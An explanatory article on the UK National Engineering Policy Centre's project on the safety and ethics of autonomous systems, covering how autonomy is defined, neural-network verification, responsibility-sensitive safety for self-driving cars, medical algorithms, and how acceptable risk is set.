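# The Royal Academy of Engineering's project on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems

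## The project and what it meant by an autonomous system

*Safety and ethics of autonomous systems* is a British policy project on machines and programs that make decisions for themselves, from self-driving cars to share-trading software. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), a partnership of UK engineering bodies led by the Royal Academy of Engineering, began the project in 2019 to work out how engineers can design and use such systems safely and ethically.

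The Academy is the UK's national academy for engineering. It dates from 1976, when 130 engineers met at Buckingham Palace as the Fellowship of Engineering, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *The Academy's history*. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) grew out of Professor John Uff's 2017 review of the profession, according to the Academy, and opened in January 2019 to give policymakers one route to engineering advice instead of several dozen. It had 38 member bodies in its early days and 43 when the project was publishing, and it now lists 42.

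### Publications

The Academy had taken up the subject ten years before the project began, so the list starts with a forerunner:

- August 2009: the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*, on driverless road vehicles and smart homes.
- June 2020: the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Safety and ethics of autonomous systems* (2020), the overview report, on challenges common to all sectors.
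- December 2020: the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), the first sector study.
- March 2023: the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), the second sector study.
- March 2023: the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Autonomous systems* (2023), the report of a workshop on technical standards.

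The forerunner and the later publications share at least one contributor. In the blog post *Autonomous Systems*, McCarthy (2009) describes producing the 2009 report from a workshop at the Academy, and both 2023 publications credit her among the Academy staff.

The June date for the overview report is an inference. Euro-CASE, an association of European engineering academies, catalogued the report under 1 June 2020, but *National Engineering Policy Centre identifies challenges for the development of autonomous systems* (2020), a news item from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT), announced it on 12 August. The news item repeats the Academy's press notice almost word for word, so 12 August may be when the report was publicised, not when it was published. News items often appear late, and a cataloguer has little reason to list an August report under June.

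In the transport study, the NEPC promised a third sector study, on social media, which seems never to have been published. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *How safe is safe enough*, the press notice for the transport study, repeated the promise. The healthcare study, the second in the series, came out more than two years later and did not announce a third. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Responsible AI*, a web page listing the Academy's work on data and AI up to November 2026, does not include a social media study either. This is weak evidence by itself, because the page has a single entry for the whole project and does not list the transport and healthcare studies separately.

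### The working group and its methods

Professor Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, chaired the working group. The 2023 publications list twelve members, six of them Fellows of the Academy. The academics included Muffy Calder of Glasgow and Michael Fisher of Manchester, who studies how to prove mathematically that a robot will choose correctly. Paul Newman was chief technical officer of the self-driving software company Oxbotica. Other members were fellows of the professional bodies for marine, agricultural and mechanical engineering.

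The group gathered its evidence mostly by asking people. It held a half-day meeting at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. The industry analyst Valentijn de Leeuw reported in *Safety and Ethics of Autonomous Systems* that only one major supplier of industrial automation attended. The group consulted engineers, policymakers, regulators and members of the public for the overview report. A transport roundtable followed on 15 January, almost certainly in 2020, with experts on road, rail, sea and air. Academy staff interviewed healthcare experts throughout 2021, and on 28 April 2022 the Academy brought regulators and standards bodies together for the workshop.

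Roundtables and interviews are a good way to find out what worries practitioners, but a poor way to measure how big each worry is. The two sector studies and the workshop report contain case studies but no trials by the NEPC, so their claims about how autonomous systems behave are expert judgement.

### The six challenges

The Royal Academy of Engineering's press notice on the overview report and a one-page framework annexed to the transport study set out the six challenges:

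- Technical: engineers need new ways to verify a system (check that it meets its specification) and to validate it (check that specification and system suit the real use), alongside simulation and real-world trials.
- Professional responsibility: standards and codes of practice have to change engineers' culture, and have to keep changing as good practice emerges.
- Regulation: the UK needs agile regulation that connects the regulators of many sectors, and policymakers should consider carefully where standards need the force of law.
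- Oversight: somebody has to judge whether a system's benefits justify its uncertainty and risk, and it gets harder to say who has authority and who is liable as systems move into larger and more complex settings.
- Public acceptance: the public should be more involved before a new system goes into use, so that people and service providers can build trust.
- Ethics: the design process needs a way for people to settle moral uncertainty together, reflectively and in the open.

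These are headings more than findings, and they overlap. Professional responsibility, regulation and oversight all concern who is accountable for a system. The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) meant to test the list on particular sectors. The first test, on transport, went smoothly, and the study uses the six headings throughout its discussion. By the healthcare study, the NEPC had replaced them with five others: how to assure safety, how to regulate, who is morally and legally accountable, how to get and share good patient data, and whether staff and patients have the skills and trust to use such systems. The original six had no heading for data, but healthcare turned out to need one.

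### Automated and autonomous

In the press notice, Jennings justified treating autonomous systems as a separate class by saying that engineers have generally worked out how to automate processes safely, but that handing over complex decisions is a different matter. It is therefore important where automation ends and autonomy begins.

The project defined autonomous systems as those that "make informed decisions for themselves in complex environments". An automated system, by contrast, carries out set functions or advises a person who makes the decision. The definition covers software as well as machines and does not require the system to learn.

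The Academy had previously defined autonomous systems in other ways. In 2009 it set out a scale of four grades, with no fixed boundaries between them: controlled systems, such as an ordinary car; supervised systems, such as a programmed lathe; automatic systems, such as a lift; and autonomous systems, which adapt, learn and make "decisions" (the scare quotes are the Academy's). *Innovation in autonomous systems* (2015) used a much broader definition, covering any machine that chooses its next operation based on the result of the last one or on what it senses. This included aircraft autopilots and domestic washing machines. The report came from an event about markets, and it argued openly that a broader definition would help the UK sell more of the technology. A project on safety needs a definition narrow enough to pick out the systems that existing methods cannot handle.

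Does the 2020 definition do that? It is easiest to see on cases.

The Docklands Light Railway in east London has run without a driver since 1987, and nobody approves each stop and start. The National Engineering Policy Centre's transport study still classifies it as automated rather than autonomous, because a train on its own track meets few situations that its designers did not foresee. On London Underground's partly automated lines, software starts and stops the train, but an operator still decides when it is safe to close the doors, where passengers, bags and pushchairs make the situation less predictable. A driverless system is therefore not necessarily autonomous. The distinction depends mostly on whether the environment is "complex", a term with no stated threshold.

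The London meeting gave a trading algorithm as an example of an autonomous system with no physical body. Many trading programs fit the definition well, since they buy and sell without human approval in a market that reacts to them. But a program that sells a share whenever the price drops by five per cent also acts alone in that market, and it is as simple as a thermostat. Excluding it depends on the word "informed" in the definition, and on how much the program takes into account. Engineers use the term even more loosely. *Opportunities in autonomy* (Short, 2020), written by the technology director of the defence company BAE Systems for a debate the Academy hosted, calls a car's airbag "deterministic autonomy", although an airbag is only automation by the project's definition.

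Whether a diagnostic tool is automated or autonomous depends on whether a clinician checks its results, not on its software. Skin Analytics has trained a model to detect skin cancer, and a clinician double-checks what it reports. The National Engineering Policy Centre therefore counts it as automated, and by the same reasoning found in 2023 that no system in healthcare was yet operating autonomously. The classification also depends on how carefully the clinician checks. The healthcare study raises the concern that busy staff will rely too much on such tools, and if a doctor confirms every result without reading it, the tool is in practice autonomous.

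The project's last publications came out in March 2023, before AI agents were in general use. These agents are language models that receive a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They easily meet the definition because they gather information, choose their own actions and work in messy environments such as the internet. But users can usually set an agent to ask permission before each action, which by the healthcare reasoning makes it something like decision support. Many people let an agent read files freely but make it ask before deleting any, so within a single task the same system is autonomous for some actions and closer to decision support for others. The definition therefore describes an agent's permission for a particular action better than it describes the whole product.

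### Is non-determinism the difficulty?

In its workshop report, the National Engineering Policy Centre described autonomous systems as "typically designed to be non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can lead to different outcomes. Andrew White of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the UK's nuclear safety regulator, told the workshop the same about AI systems, and gave this as the reason developers cannot always supply evidence for every possible outcome.

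This diagnosis looks wrong, or at best partial, partly because "non-deterministic" covers several different things. Some systems draw at random. A language model, for example, normally picks each next word at random, with some words more likely than others, though an operator can switch this off. Other systems keep learning while in use, so the system in use is no longer the one that passed its tests. Others only look non-deterministic because their inputs never repeat. The National Engineering Policy Centre's transport study describes this last kind when it argues that autonomous systems decide according to the specific circumstances, and that the same inputs will therefore not always give the same outputs. But the circumstances are inputs. A car that brakes earlier on a wet road than on a dry one has received two different inputs, and may be deterministic.

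The healthcare study supplies the counterexample. The medical systems it describes use locked algorithms, that is, trained models whose developers fix them before use. A neural network of this sort computes

output = f(input, weights)

where the weights are the numbers that training has set. Once the weights stop changing, the same scan gives the same answer every time, and the National Engineering Policy Centre says plainly that such systems are deterministic in use.

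Neural networks are still hard to verify. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2020), summarising a US expert panel on the safety and certification of autonomy, illustrate the problem with code coverage, a measure that the aviation software standard DO-178C uses. Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. It is informative for ordinary software because different behaviours sit in different branches of the code, and a tester has to run each one. A neural network does nearly all its computation in the same few loops of multiplication and addition, whatever the input, so one test case can achieve full coverage while showing only how the network handles that case. Several panel members thought this mismatch between current practice and the new design methods mattered more than an exact definition of autonomy.

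It is also impossible to test every input. A small greyscale image, 100 pixels by 100 with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number about 24,000 digits long. If a deterministic system passes a test on one of those images, it will pass again on the same image. This repeatability lets engineers reproduce a fault, but it does not guarantee that the system will pass on a slightly different image.

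Randomness can be harmless. A lottery machine is highly non-deterministic, but an inspector can describe in one sentence what it should do.

Open environments explain more of an autonomous system's unpredictability than randomness inside it does. During the first wave of COVID-19, developers trained models on patients from February to June 2020 to predict which arrivals at emergency departments would need intensive care. The predictions were accurate at the time, but by 2023 the same models performed poorly because the patients catching the virus had changed. Nothing random had happened inside the models. The National Engineering Policy Centre gives this example under a heading about the pitfalls of self-learning, which is odd because these models did not keep learning. It addresses self-learning only at the end, where it supposes that a model that had adapted would by now give outputs that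 nobody could have predicted from its behaviour in 2020.

The engineers in the discussions mostly blamed the environment too. De Leeuw reports that experts at the London meeting expected trouble from situations missing from the training data and from inaccurate models of the physical world. Short uses the vocabulary of non-determinism, but he says an autonomous car is hard to prove safe because nobody can define in advance every situation it will face.

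Autonomous systems are also hard to verify because their specifications are incomplete. Verification compares a system with a statement of what it should do. For a lift, that statement can be as short as "do not move with the doors open" and still be nearly complete. Nobody has written an equivalent for recognising a cancerous mole, so developers use training examples instead. Driving has a written code, but the transport roundtable was unsure whether a car should also follow the unwritten courtesies that other drivers expect.

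These two causes do not cover everything. A network that plays a board game operates in a closed world with complete rules, but it is still very hard to prove that it will never blunder, because its behaviour depends on millions of weights that no engineer wrote. As the American panel said, that difficulty comes from the design method. All of these causes apply to an AI agent, along with real randomness. Turning off the random choice of words removes only the randomness. If the agent repeats the same task on the live web a day later, the pages it reads will have changed.

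## Showing that an autonomous system is safe

In aviation, defence, healthcare and other closely regulated industries, a developer often has to give the regulator a safety case before a system goes into use. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The British offshore industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They use "assurance" to mean giving people justified confidence in something, which for engineers is usually safety.

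A safety case is structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe in a particular city centre. Narrower claims sit below it, such as that the taxi will not run into the car in front. The evidence is at the bottom and consists of proofs, test results and records from use. This evidence is hard to provide for autonomous systems, because their specifications are incomplete and nobody can test every situation they will meet.

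### The project's argument

The National Engineering Policy Centre made most of its argument about evidence in the transport study. It first argued that engineers have to test and validate the system as a whole. Hardware and software components depend on one another once they are joined, so testing each one alone does not show how the whole system behaves.

The whole system can include people. The National Engineering Policy Centre's healthcare study discusses machines that choose and deliver drug doses in intensive care. Such a machine might get every dose right, but the nurse who used to give the drug also checked on the patient at the same time. The ward may lose those checks, and testing the machine alone would not reveal the loss.

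The transport study then discussed formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system behaves as designed. Self-driving software runs to millions of lines and changes constantly. Developers of self-driving demonstrators could change their software and load it onto the test fleet in six hours, whereas in rail the same job took eight weeks of development and another 17 weeks of safety work. For end-to-end machine learning, in which one network turns camera images straight into driving commands, the NEPC said that engineers could not currently apply formal methods. It concluded that they would have to develop new verification methods and use them alongside simulation and real-world trials. The healthcare study also covered runtime verification, which checks during use that the system stays within its predicted boundaries.

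Most of this is sensible, but the NEPC was wrong to write that software "has historically been assured with formal methods". Most software has only ever been tested, though a few programs, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, have complete formal proofs.

Frequent updates are also a bigger problem for road trials than for proofs, because a computer can rerun an automatic proof overnight, while road miles are much harder to repeat. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) pointed out that changing one line of the planning software invalidates the earlier miles as evidence, since nobody knows whether the change added a new fault.

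### Proofs about neural networks

The NEPC's claim about end-to-end learning was fair for the networks that drive real cars, and it largely still is. But by 2020 it was already too strong for neural networks in general. Researchers had verified small networks that produce collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, and an annual competition for verification tools began that year.

The leading technique is bound propagation. A verifier takes a range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel. It works through the network layer by layer to compute a range that must contain all the outputs for those inputs. If every output in that range gives the same label, the verifier has proved that the network labels all those inputs the same way.

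The computed range is never too narrow, but it is often too wide. For example, if x can be anything from 0 to 1, x − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges subtracts one range from the other and gets −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and treating each half separately narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5. Real verifiers use better methods, but they still do a lot of splitting, and hard problems can take days.

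Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

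The 94% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because almost a third of the problems came from one set that uses tiny networks with about 4,000 weights. Only 18 problems used the largest network, which has 138 million weights. The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, though only one from the winner.

Networks that are easy to verify also tend to perform worse. One set of problems used image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. The most accurate labelled 85% of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove correctness and stability for only 60%, even with changes of just 2 brightness steps. Stability is also a limited guarantee, because nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian". The proof shows only that pictures very similar to one labelled picture get the same label.

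Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tested the NEPC's claim more directly in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They applied bound propagation to small networks that steer a car straight from camera images. They trained four networks in a simulator, two for a highway and two for a city road. For each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks controlled only the steering, and the car moved at a constant 20 mph.

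For each point on the route, the researchers took a clear image and, say, a foggy one, and defined every blend of the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then computed the largest average steering error that any pattern of fog along the route could cause, and compared it with the error that would take the car out of its lane. On the highway, the result matched the simulated drive in all six cases of bad conditions. On the city road, the verifier did not certify the more widely trained network in fog or at night, although the network had kept the car in its lane in both. The calculation includes the worst possible pattern of fog, thickening and thinning from point to point, and none of the simulated drives had fog like that.

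The paper's most striking claim is that its method finds failures between the test cases. For the city network trained only on clear conditions, the steering error was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 at 41% strength, so a check at full strength alone would have passed it. The evidence is still weak. In the simulator the car left its lane in full fog too, which the larger error at 41% does not explain. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, and a blend of a clear picture and a foggy one may not look much like light fog.

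Formal methods now work on some end-to-end driving networks, but only small ones in simple settings. Newer driving systems build on far larger models that handle both images and language, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists verification as an open difficulty for one of these systems. The survey also describes how engineers can make the problem easier by training a system end to end but still having it output intermediate results, such as a map of the occupied space around the car, which other software can check.

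### Two approaches to road safety

The transport study named two newer approaches to the safety of self-driving cars. Its introduction to them goes too far in saying that classical functional-safety assessments do not apply to autonomous systems. Functional safety deals with broken hardware and software bugs, and a self-driving car can have both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call functional safety necessary but not sufficient, since a car with no faults can still make a dangerous decision.

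Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448, covers the hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian when low sun dazzles its camera, even though the camera is working as designed.

The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC) instead described SOTIF as a way to show that a system "would never get itself into an accident" unless somebody else made a significant error. That description fits the other approach, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They wanted a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The mix-up matters because SOTIF exists to address hazards like the dazzled car, which could hit the pedestrian without anyone else making an error. The NEPC described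 RSS itself accurately.

RSS starts from the fact that no car can be guaranteed to avoid accidents. For example, a driver in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the surrounding cars from swerving. RSS therefore turns the legal idea of a duty of care into numerical rules. They cover keeping a safe distance, cutting in, giving way, driving where the view is limited, and avoiding a crash when the car can do so without causing another.

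The safe following distance shows how this works. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind takes a moment to respond. In the worst case the rear car is speeding up during that moment and then brakes only gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it, b_min is the least the rear car will then brake, and b_max is the most the front car will brake. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

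Take two cars at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s²:

- Distance the rear car covers before it brakes: 20 + 1 = 21 m.
- Distance it covers while braking from 22 m/s: 22² / 8 = 60.5 m.
- Distance the front car covers while braking: 20² / 16 = 25 m.
- Safe gap: 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The two-second gap that British drivers learn would be 40 m at this speed. The RSS gap is longer mainly because the rear car is assumed to brake half as hard as the front one. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the RSS gap falls to about 26 m.

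The proof that the gap is enough works by induction. Two cars cannot collide without first coming closer than d. As soon as they do, the rear car must limit its acceleration to a, and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst that can happen in that time, so the cars do not touch. A stopped car may not move off until the gap is safe, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap closes.

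The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Engineers could set b_max extremely high to prevent this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example would grow to 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose these numbers.

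*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) extends the proofs by stating the rule for following another car, and a similar rule for cars approaching head-on, as theorems about a formal model. Formal proof is therefore useful even where the driving network is too large to verify, because engineers can prove the rule and make the network obey it.

The rule cannot help if the car fails to detect the vehicle in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would deal with this separately, by testing the sensors against recorded data and having at least two independent systems detect each object. This is nearly the opposite of the NEPC's advice to validate the system as a whole. Their approach could greatly reduce the testing needed, but it depends on the sensors failing independently, and thick fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

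### Simulation, trials and monitoring in use

The NEPC hoped that simulation would let engineers vary the weather, surroundings and reflections to create scenes that no car has encountered. But it is hard to know whether a simulator is realistic enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator can predict one car's accident rate very well and still be wrong about the next version of the software. The new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers may not be confused in the same way.

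Ghalan and colleagues had a related problem when they used a standard formula to produce fog. The images closely resembled the simulator's own fog, both to the eye and in a statistical comparison, but the steering network reacted to them far more strongly.

Real-world trials avoid this problem but cover far fewer situations. However, they reveal things that nobody thought to simulate. The transport study, for example, reports that trials exposed mismatches between what vehicles decided and what people expected.

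*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) recommends using different methods to check one another, since each has gaps. Proofs are precise but often concern a simplified model of the system, physical tests are realistic but never exhaustive, and simulation is somewhere in between. If a track test shows that a robot stops more slowly than the model assumes, for example, engineers can correct the model and run the proof again. Michael Fisher of the project's working group and Andrew White of the nuclear regulator helped to write this white paper, so it is more an expansion of the project's view than independent support for it.

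The white paper also recommends monitoring in use, because the real environment will differ from the one the designers assumed. A monitor can raise an alarm when a robot exceeds a safe speed, or it can intervene. For learned components, the white paper proposes a "governor", a piece of software that sits between the component and the rest of the system and is simpler and easier to check. The RSS distance rule could serve as one. This seems the most practical answer to the limits of formal proof, at least where someone can write a simple rule for what is unsafe.

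### Medical algorithms that stay fixed while patients change

No such rule exists for a mole that may be cancerous, so in medicine the governor has usually been a clinician. The National Engineering Policy Centre's healthcare study describes how Skin Analytics manages its skin cancer model. The company trains the model on labelled data until it reaches the required standard, then locks it for a period. To add new data, the company makes a new version and verifies and validates it before release.

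Locking a model stops it from changing, but its patients can still change, as they did for the COVID-19 intensive-care models. A self-learning model might have adapted, but its original tests would then have applied to a version no longer in use. Both kinds of model therefore need their results checked for as long as they are used.

A model's predictions are easier to check when the outcomes are known soon. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of needing intensive care, about 20 of them should need it, and the hospital will know within weeks whether they did. But if a model wrongly classifies a mole as harmless, doctors may not discover the cancer for years.

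This matters more now that Skin Analytics has gone beyond decision support. In 2025 its tool, DERM, obtained a European Class III CE mark that covers decisions without a clinician's review. Without that review, the tool is autonomous by the NEPC's definition. The company also loses a source of evidence, because each clinician's check tested the model in use, and it now needs another way to find the cancers that the tool misses.

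The healthcare study reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved several devices with locked algorithms, and that it reviewed in advance any major change that could significantly affect performance or safety. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve "predetermined change control plans", in which a developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

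The NEPC wanted regulators to reassess any model that a developer has to retrain on a different dataset because the population has changed. A change control plan moves much of that assessment to the start, which is quicker. But it only works for changes the developer can foresee, so a plan written in 2019 is unlikely to have covered COVID-19.

### The three workshop standards

For its 2022 workshop, the National Engineering Policy Centre chose three documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. All three are meant for any autonomous system, physical or software.

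IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that was already complete when the workshop took place, starts from the principle that people should always be able to find out why a system did what it did. It sets out measurable levels of transparency, so that a buyer can specify a level before development and check afterwards that the system meets it. Different people need different information, so the standard deals separately with users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

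IEEE 7009, published in 2024, covers fail-safe design. It sets a baseline for mechanisms that limit harm when a system fails with nobody on hand to take over, and it gives ways to measure and certify how safely a system can fail. What counts as failing safely depends on the system and its surroundings. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

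P2817, a guide that was still a draft at the time of the workshop, helps developers build a verification process from formal proof, simulation, statistical estimates, real-world tests and runtime checks. The project recommended essentially the same combination.

None of the three specifies how safe a system must be, so a developer could follow them all and still build a system that is too unsafe to use. A buyer can ask for a low level of transparency under 7001, each sector defines "safe enough" for itself under 7009, and P2817 covers how a system makes its decisions more than the results of those decisions.

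## How safe is safe enough, and who decides

Both of the project's sector studies include the heading "How safe is safe enough?" In its answers, the NEPC conflated how much risk a system poses, how much risk people will accept, and whether a use is fair. Tests and accident records can measure the risk, and surveys and public debate can show what people accept. Fairness depends on who benefits and who gets hurt, so a system can be popular and reasonably safe overall but still unfair to the few people it harms.

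The project was also inconsistent about who should decide. In the transport study, the National Engineering Policy Centre wanted industry, regulators and the people affected to set safety standards together. In the healthcare study, it put more weight on patients and the public, because patients carry the largest risk. According to the Centre's account of the standards workshop, Andrew White of the nuclear regulator said that regulators define the acceptable level.

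### The figure of 10⁻⁷

The two sector studies contain only one number for acceptable risk. In the transport study, the National Engineering Policy Centre put it at 10⁻⁷ for roads, reasoning that adding autonomous vehicles should not affect the death rate of a typical healthy young person. It introduced the figure alongside the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, so 10⁻⁷ is a tenth of a micromort. But it gave no source for the figure and did not say whether the risk was per year, per hour or per some other unit of exposure, which makes a large difference to how much risk the figure allows.

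The reasoning closely matches a rule called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), from the European railway standard EN 50126. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) lists it among the risk frameworks for self-driving cars. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) explains that the rule starts from the death rate at about age ten, when it is lowest. Any one technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, because people live with many such systems at once. The limit is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per person per year, or 2.5 micromorts, based on recent German death rates.

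So the reasoning probably comes from MEM, but the number does not fit it under any obvious unit:

- Per year, 10⁻⁷ is 25 times stricter than MEM. It equals the chance of being struck by lightning, which some engineers use as the level below which nobody expects further precautions.
- Per hour of driving, it is much looser than MEM. Somebody who drives for an hour a day would use up the whole yearly allowance by 25 January.
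- Per kilometre, it would make the cars about 65 times as deadly as today's traffic on German motorways, so the NEPC cannot have meant this.

Perhaps somebody at the roundtable combined the MEM reasoning with the lightning figure, but that is a guess.

MEM is also an odd rule for cars because it doesn't account for the risk of whatever the new system replaces. Junietz and colleagues' figures imply about 1.5 deaths per billion kilometres on German motorways. Someone who drives 4,000 km a year on them faces an annual risk of death of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so ordinary driving on some of the safest roads already exceeds the limit. A self-driving car twice as safe would also exceed it, even though switching to it would save lives.

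A different railway rule avoids this by requiring a new system to be at least as good as the existing one. For the users of a self-driving car, Junietz and colleagues add together the limits from the two rules, which gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year. They allow users slightly more risk than driving today because users choose the car and benefit from it. Passers-by don't choose the car or benefit from it, so their limit is about 34 times lower, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year. This lower limit applies to the total risk from all the self-driving cars around them, so each car has to be safer as the cars become more common.

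These proposals concern what people ought to find acceptable, but Junietz and colleagues warn that people may not accept them. A fatal crash in the first days of public driving could turn people against the cars even if it were just bad luck.

### How long a test would take

The NEPC admitted that it would be difficult to prove a car had met the figure before wide-scale use. A worked example shows how difficult. Assume that 10⁻⁷ means deaths per hour of driving, and that deaths occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of no deaths in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that a car is within the limit, engineers need a test so long that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a death:

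e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

A fleet of 100 vehicles running nonstop covers 876,000 hours a year, so the test would take 34 years, or 54 if one person died during it. Even a car twice as safe as the limit would have only a 22% chance of finishing the 30 million hours without a death. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the software for 34 years.

The 30 million hours come to 900 million miles at 30 mph, and other estimates are larger still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three: 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers (the research institute RAND), 5 billion to show a 50% improvement (Volvo) and 30 billion to show a 99.9% improvement (Mobileye).

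Ten thousand vehicles running nonstop could drive the 30 million hours in about four months, but by then the cars would already be in wide use. Junietz and colleagues accept this, but would limit the number of cars sold at first and record every accident and near miss, as aviation does. Each new generation of airliner had a higher fatal accident rate than older ones when it entered service, but five to ten years later it had the lowest rate. They argue that a stricter approval process would have blocked that progress, and that delaying self-driving cars could lead to more deaths.

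The argument is reasonable for passengers, who chose to fly, but weaker for a cyclist who shares the road with an early robotaxi and never agreed to take part. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) would let developers accept a higher risk now for a lower one later, but only if the developers justify the trade-off explicitly in the safety case.

### The trolley problem and the manners of the road

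In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for several people, and an observer can divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. The National Engineering Policy Centre thought the problem was useful for getting the public to discuss handing decisions to machines, but misleading about driving. Every option in the problem kills someone, whereas a real car can usually brake. The observer also knows exactly who will die, while a real car has to work out where it is, what is around it and what those things might do next, and then pick the least harmful action in the time it has.

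Even when they face no emergency dilemma, autonomous cars distribute harm through small choices, such as how to position themselves in a lane. Menon and Alexander discuss a car that keeps further from a truck than from a small car on its other side. This protects its own passengers but puts more of the risk on the people in the small car. Suppose that a lane position adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a cyclist each time a car passes one. If a national fleet passes cyclists ten billion times a year, about ten more cyclists will die each year.

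The NEPC also asked whether a car should follow the unwritten "soft rules" of the road when another action is statistically safer. A car that surprises other drivers by braking sharply at every amber light may reduce the risk of a crash at the junction but increase the risk of being hit from behind. Pedestrians also react to how quickly a car speeds up or slows down, so even a change in braking style can alter what they do.

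Much of this conflict disappears if engineers count other people's reactions when judging which action is safest. The amber-light car did not take the safest option once the driver behind is taken into account. The remaining conflict is over behaviour that is safer but annoys people, such as crawling past parked cars near a school. In those cases the car should do the safer thing, at least where the gain is more than trivial. The NEPC left the question open and suggested that engineers may need a framework for such decisions. One practical obstacle it noted is that safety drivers disagree about what counts as a risk, so engineers have no single set of human expectations to copy.

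### Who gains and who loses

Even a large fall in total deaths can leave some people worse off. Menon and Alexander give the example of a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a crash. They argue that developers must justify any such transfer of risk, even when the total falls. They also describe two ways to share out an improvement. "Fairness in improvement" reduces every risk by a similar amount, while "fairness in outcome" tackles the largest risk first.

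In a hypothetical city, roads kill 80 pedestrians and 20 car occupants a year, and engineers can prevent 20 of these deaths. Fairness in improvement would leave 70 pedestrian and 10 occupant deaths, while fairness in outcome would leave 60 and 20. The total is 80 either way, so accident statistics cannot be used to decide which is better. According to the University of York, participants in a UK ethics workshop agreed that self-driving vehicles should raise safety for everyone and not target particular people for better outcomes. This principle rules out a car that targets small pedestrians, but it does not determine whether 70/10 or 60/20 is better.

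Some of the gains and losses in the transport study have nothing to do with crashes. The National Engineering Policy Centre asked whether money should go to mass transit or private vehicles, who would profit from passenger data, and how much weight carbon emissions should have beside safety. Its best example is shipping, where removing crews keeps people out of danger. Fishing vessels alone had 79 deaths between 2008 and 2018. But leaving one or two people aboard a mostly autonomous ship as a compromise could badly harm their mental health through isolation, and a limit in micromorts would not cover that harm.

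### Representative data and rare diseases

In healthcare, the NEPC was most worried about tools that work well only for the majority. It says in its healthcare study that training data must at least represent the population the tool is for, and that regulators should not approve a product whose developer cannot get such data. This is a good rule for common conditions, where data are usually missing because nobody collected them.

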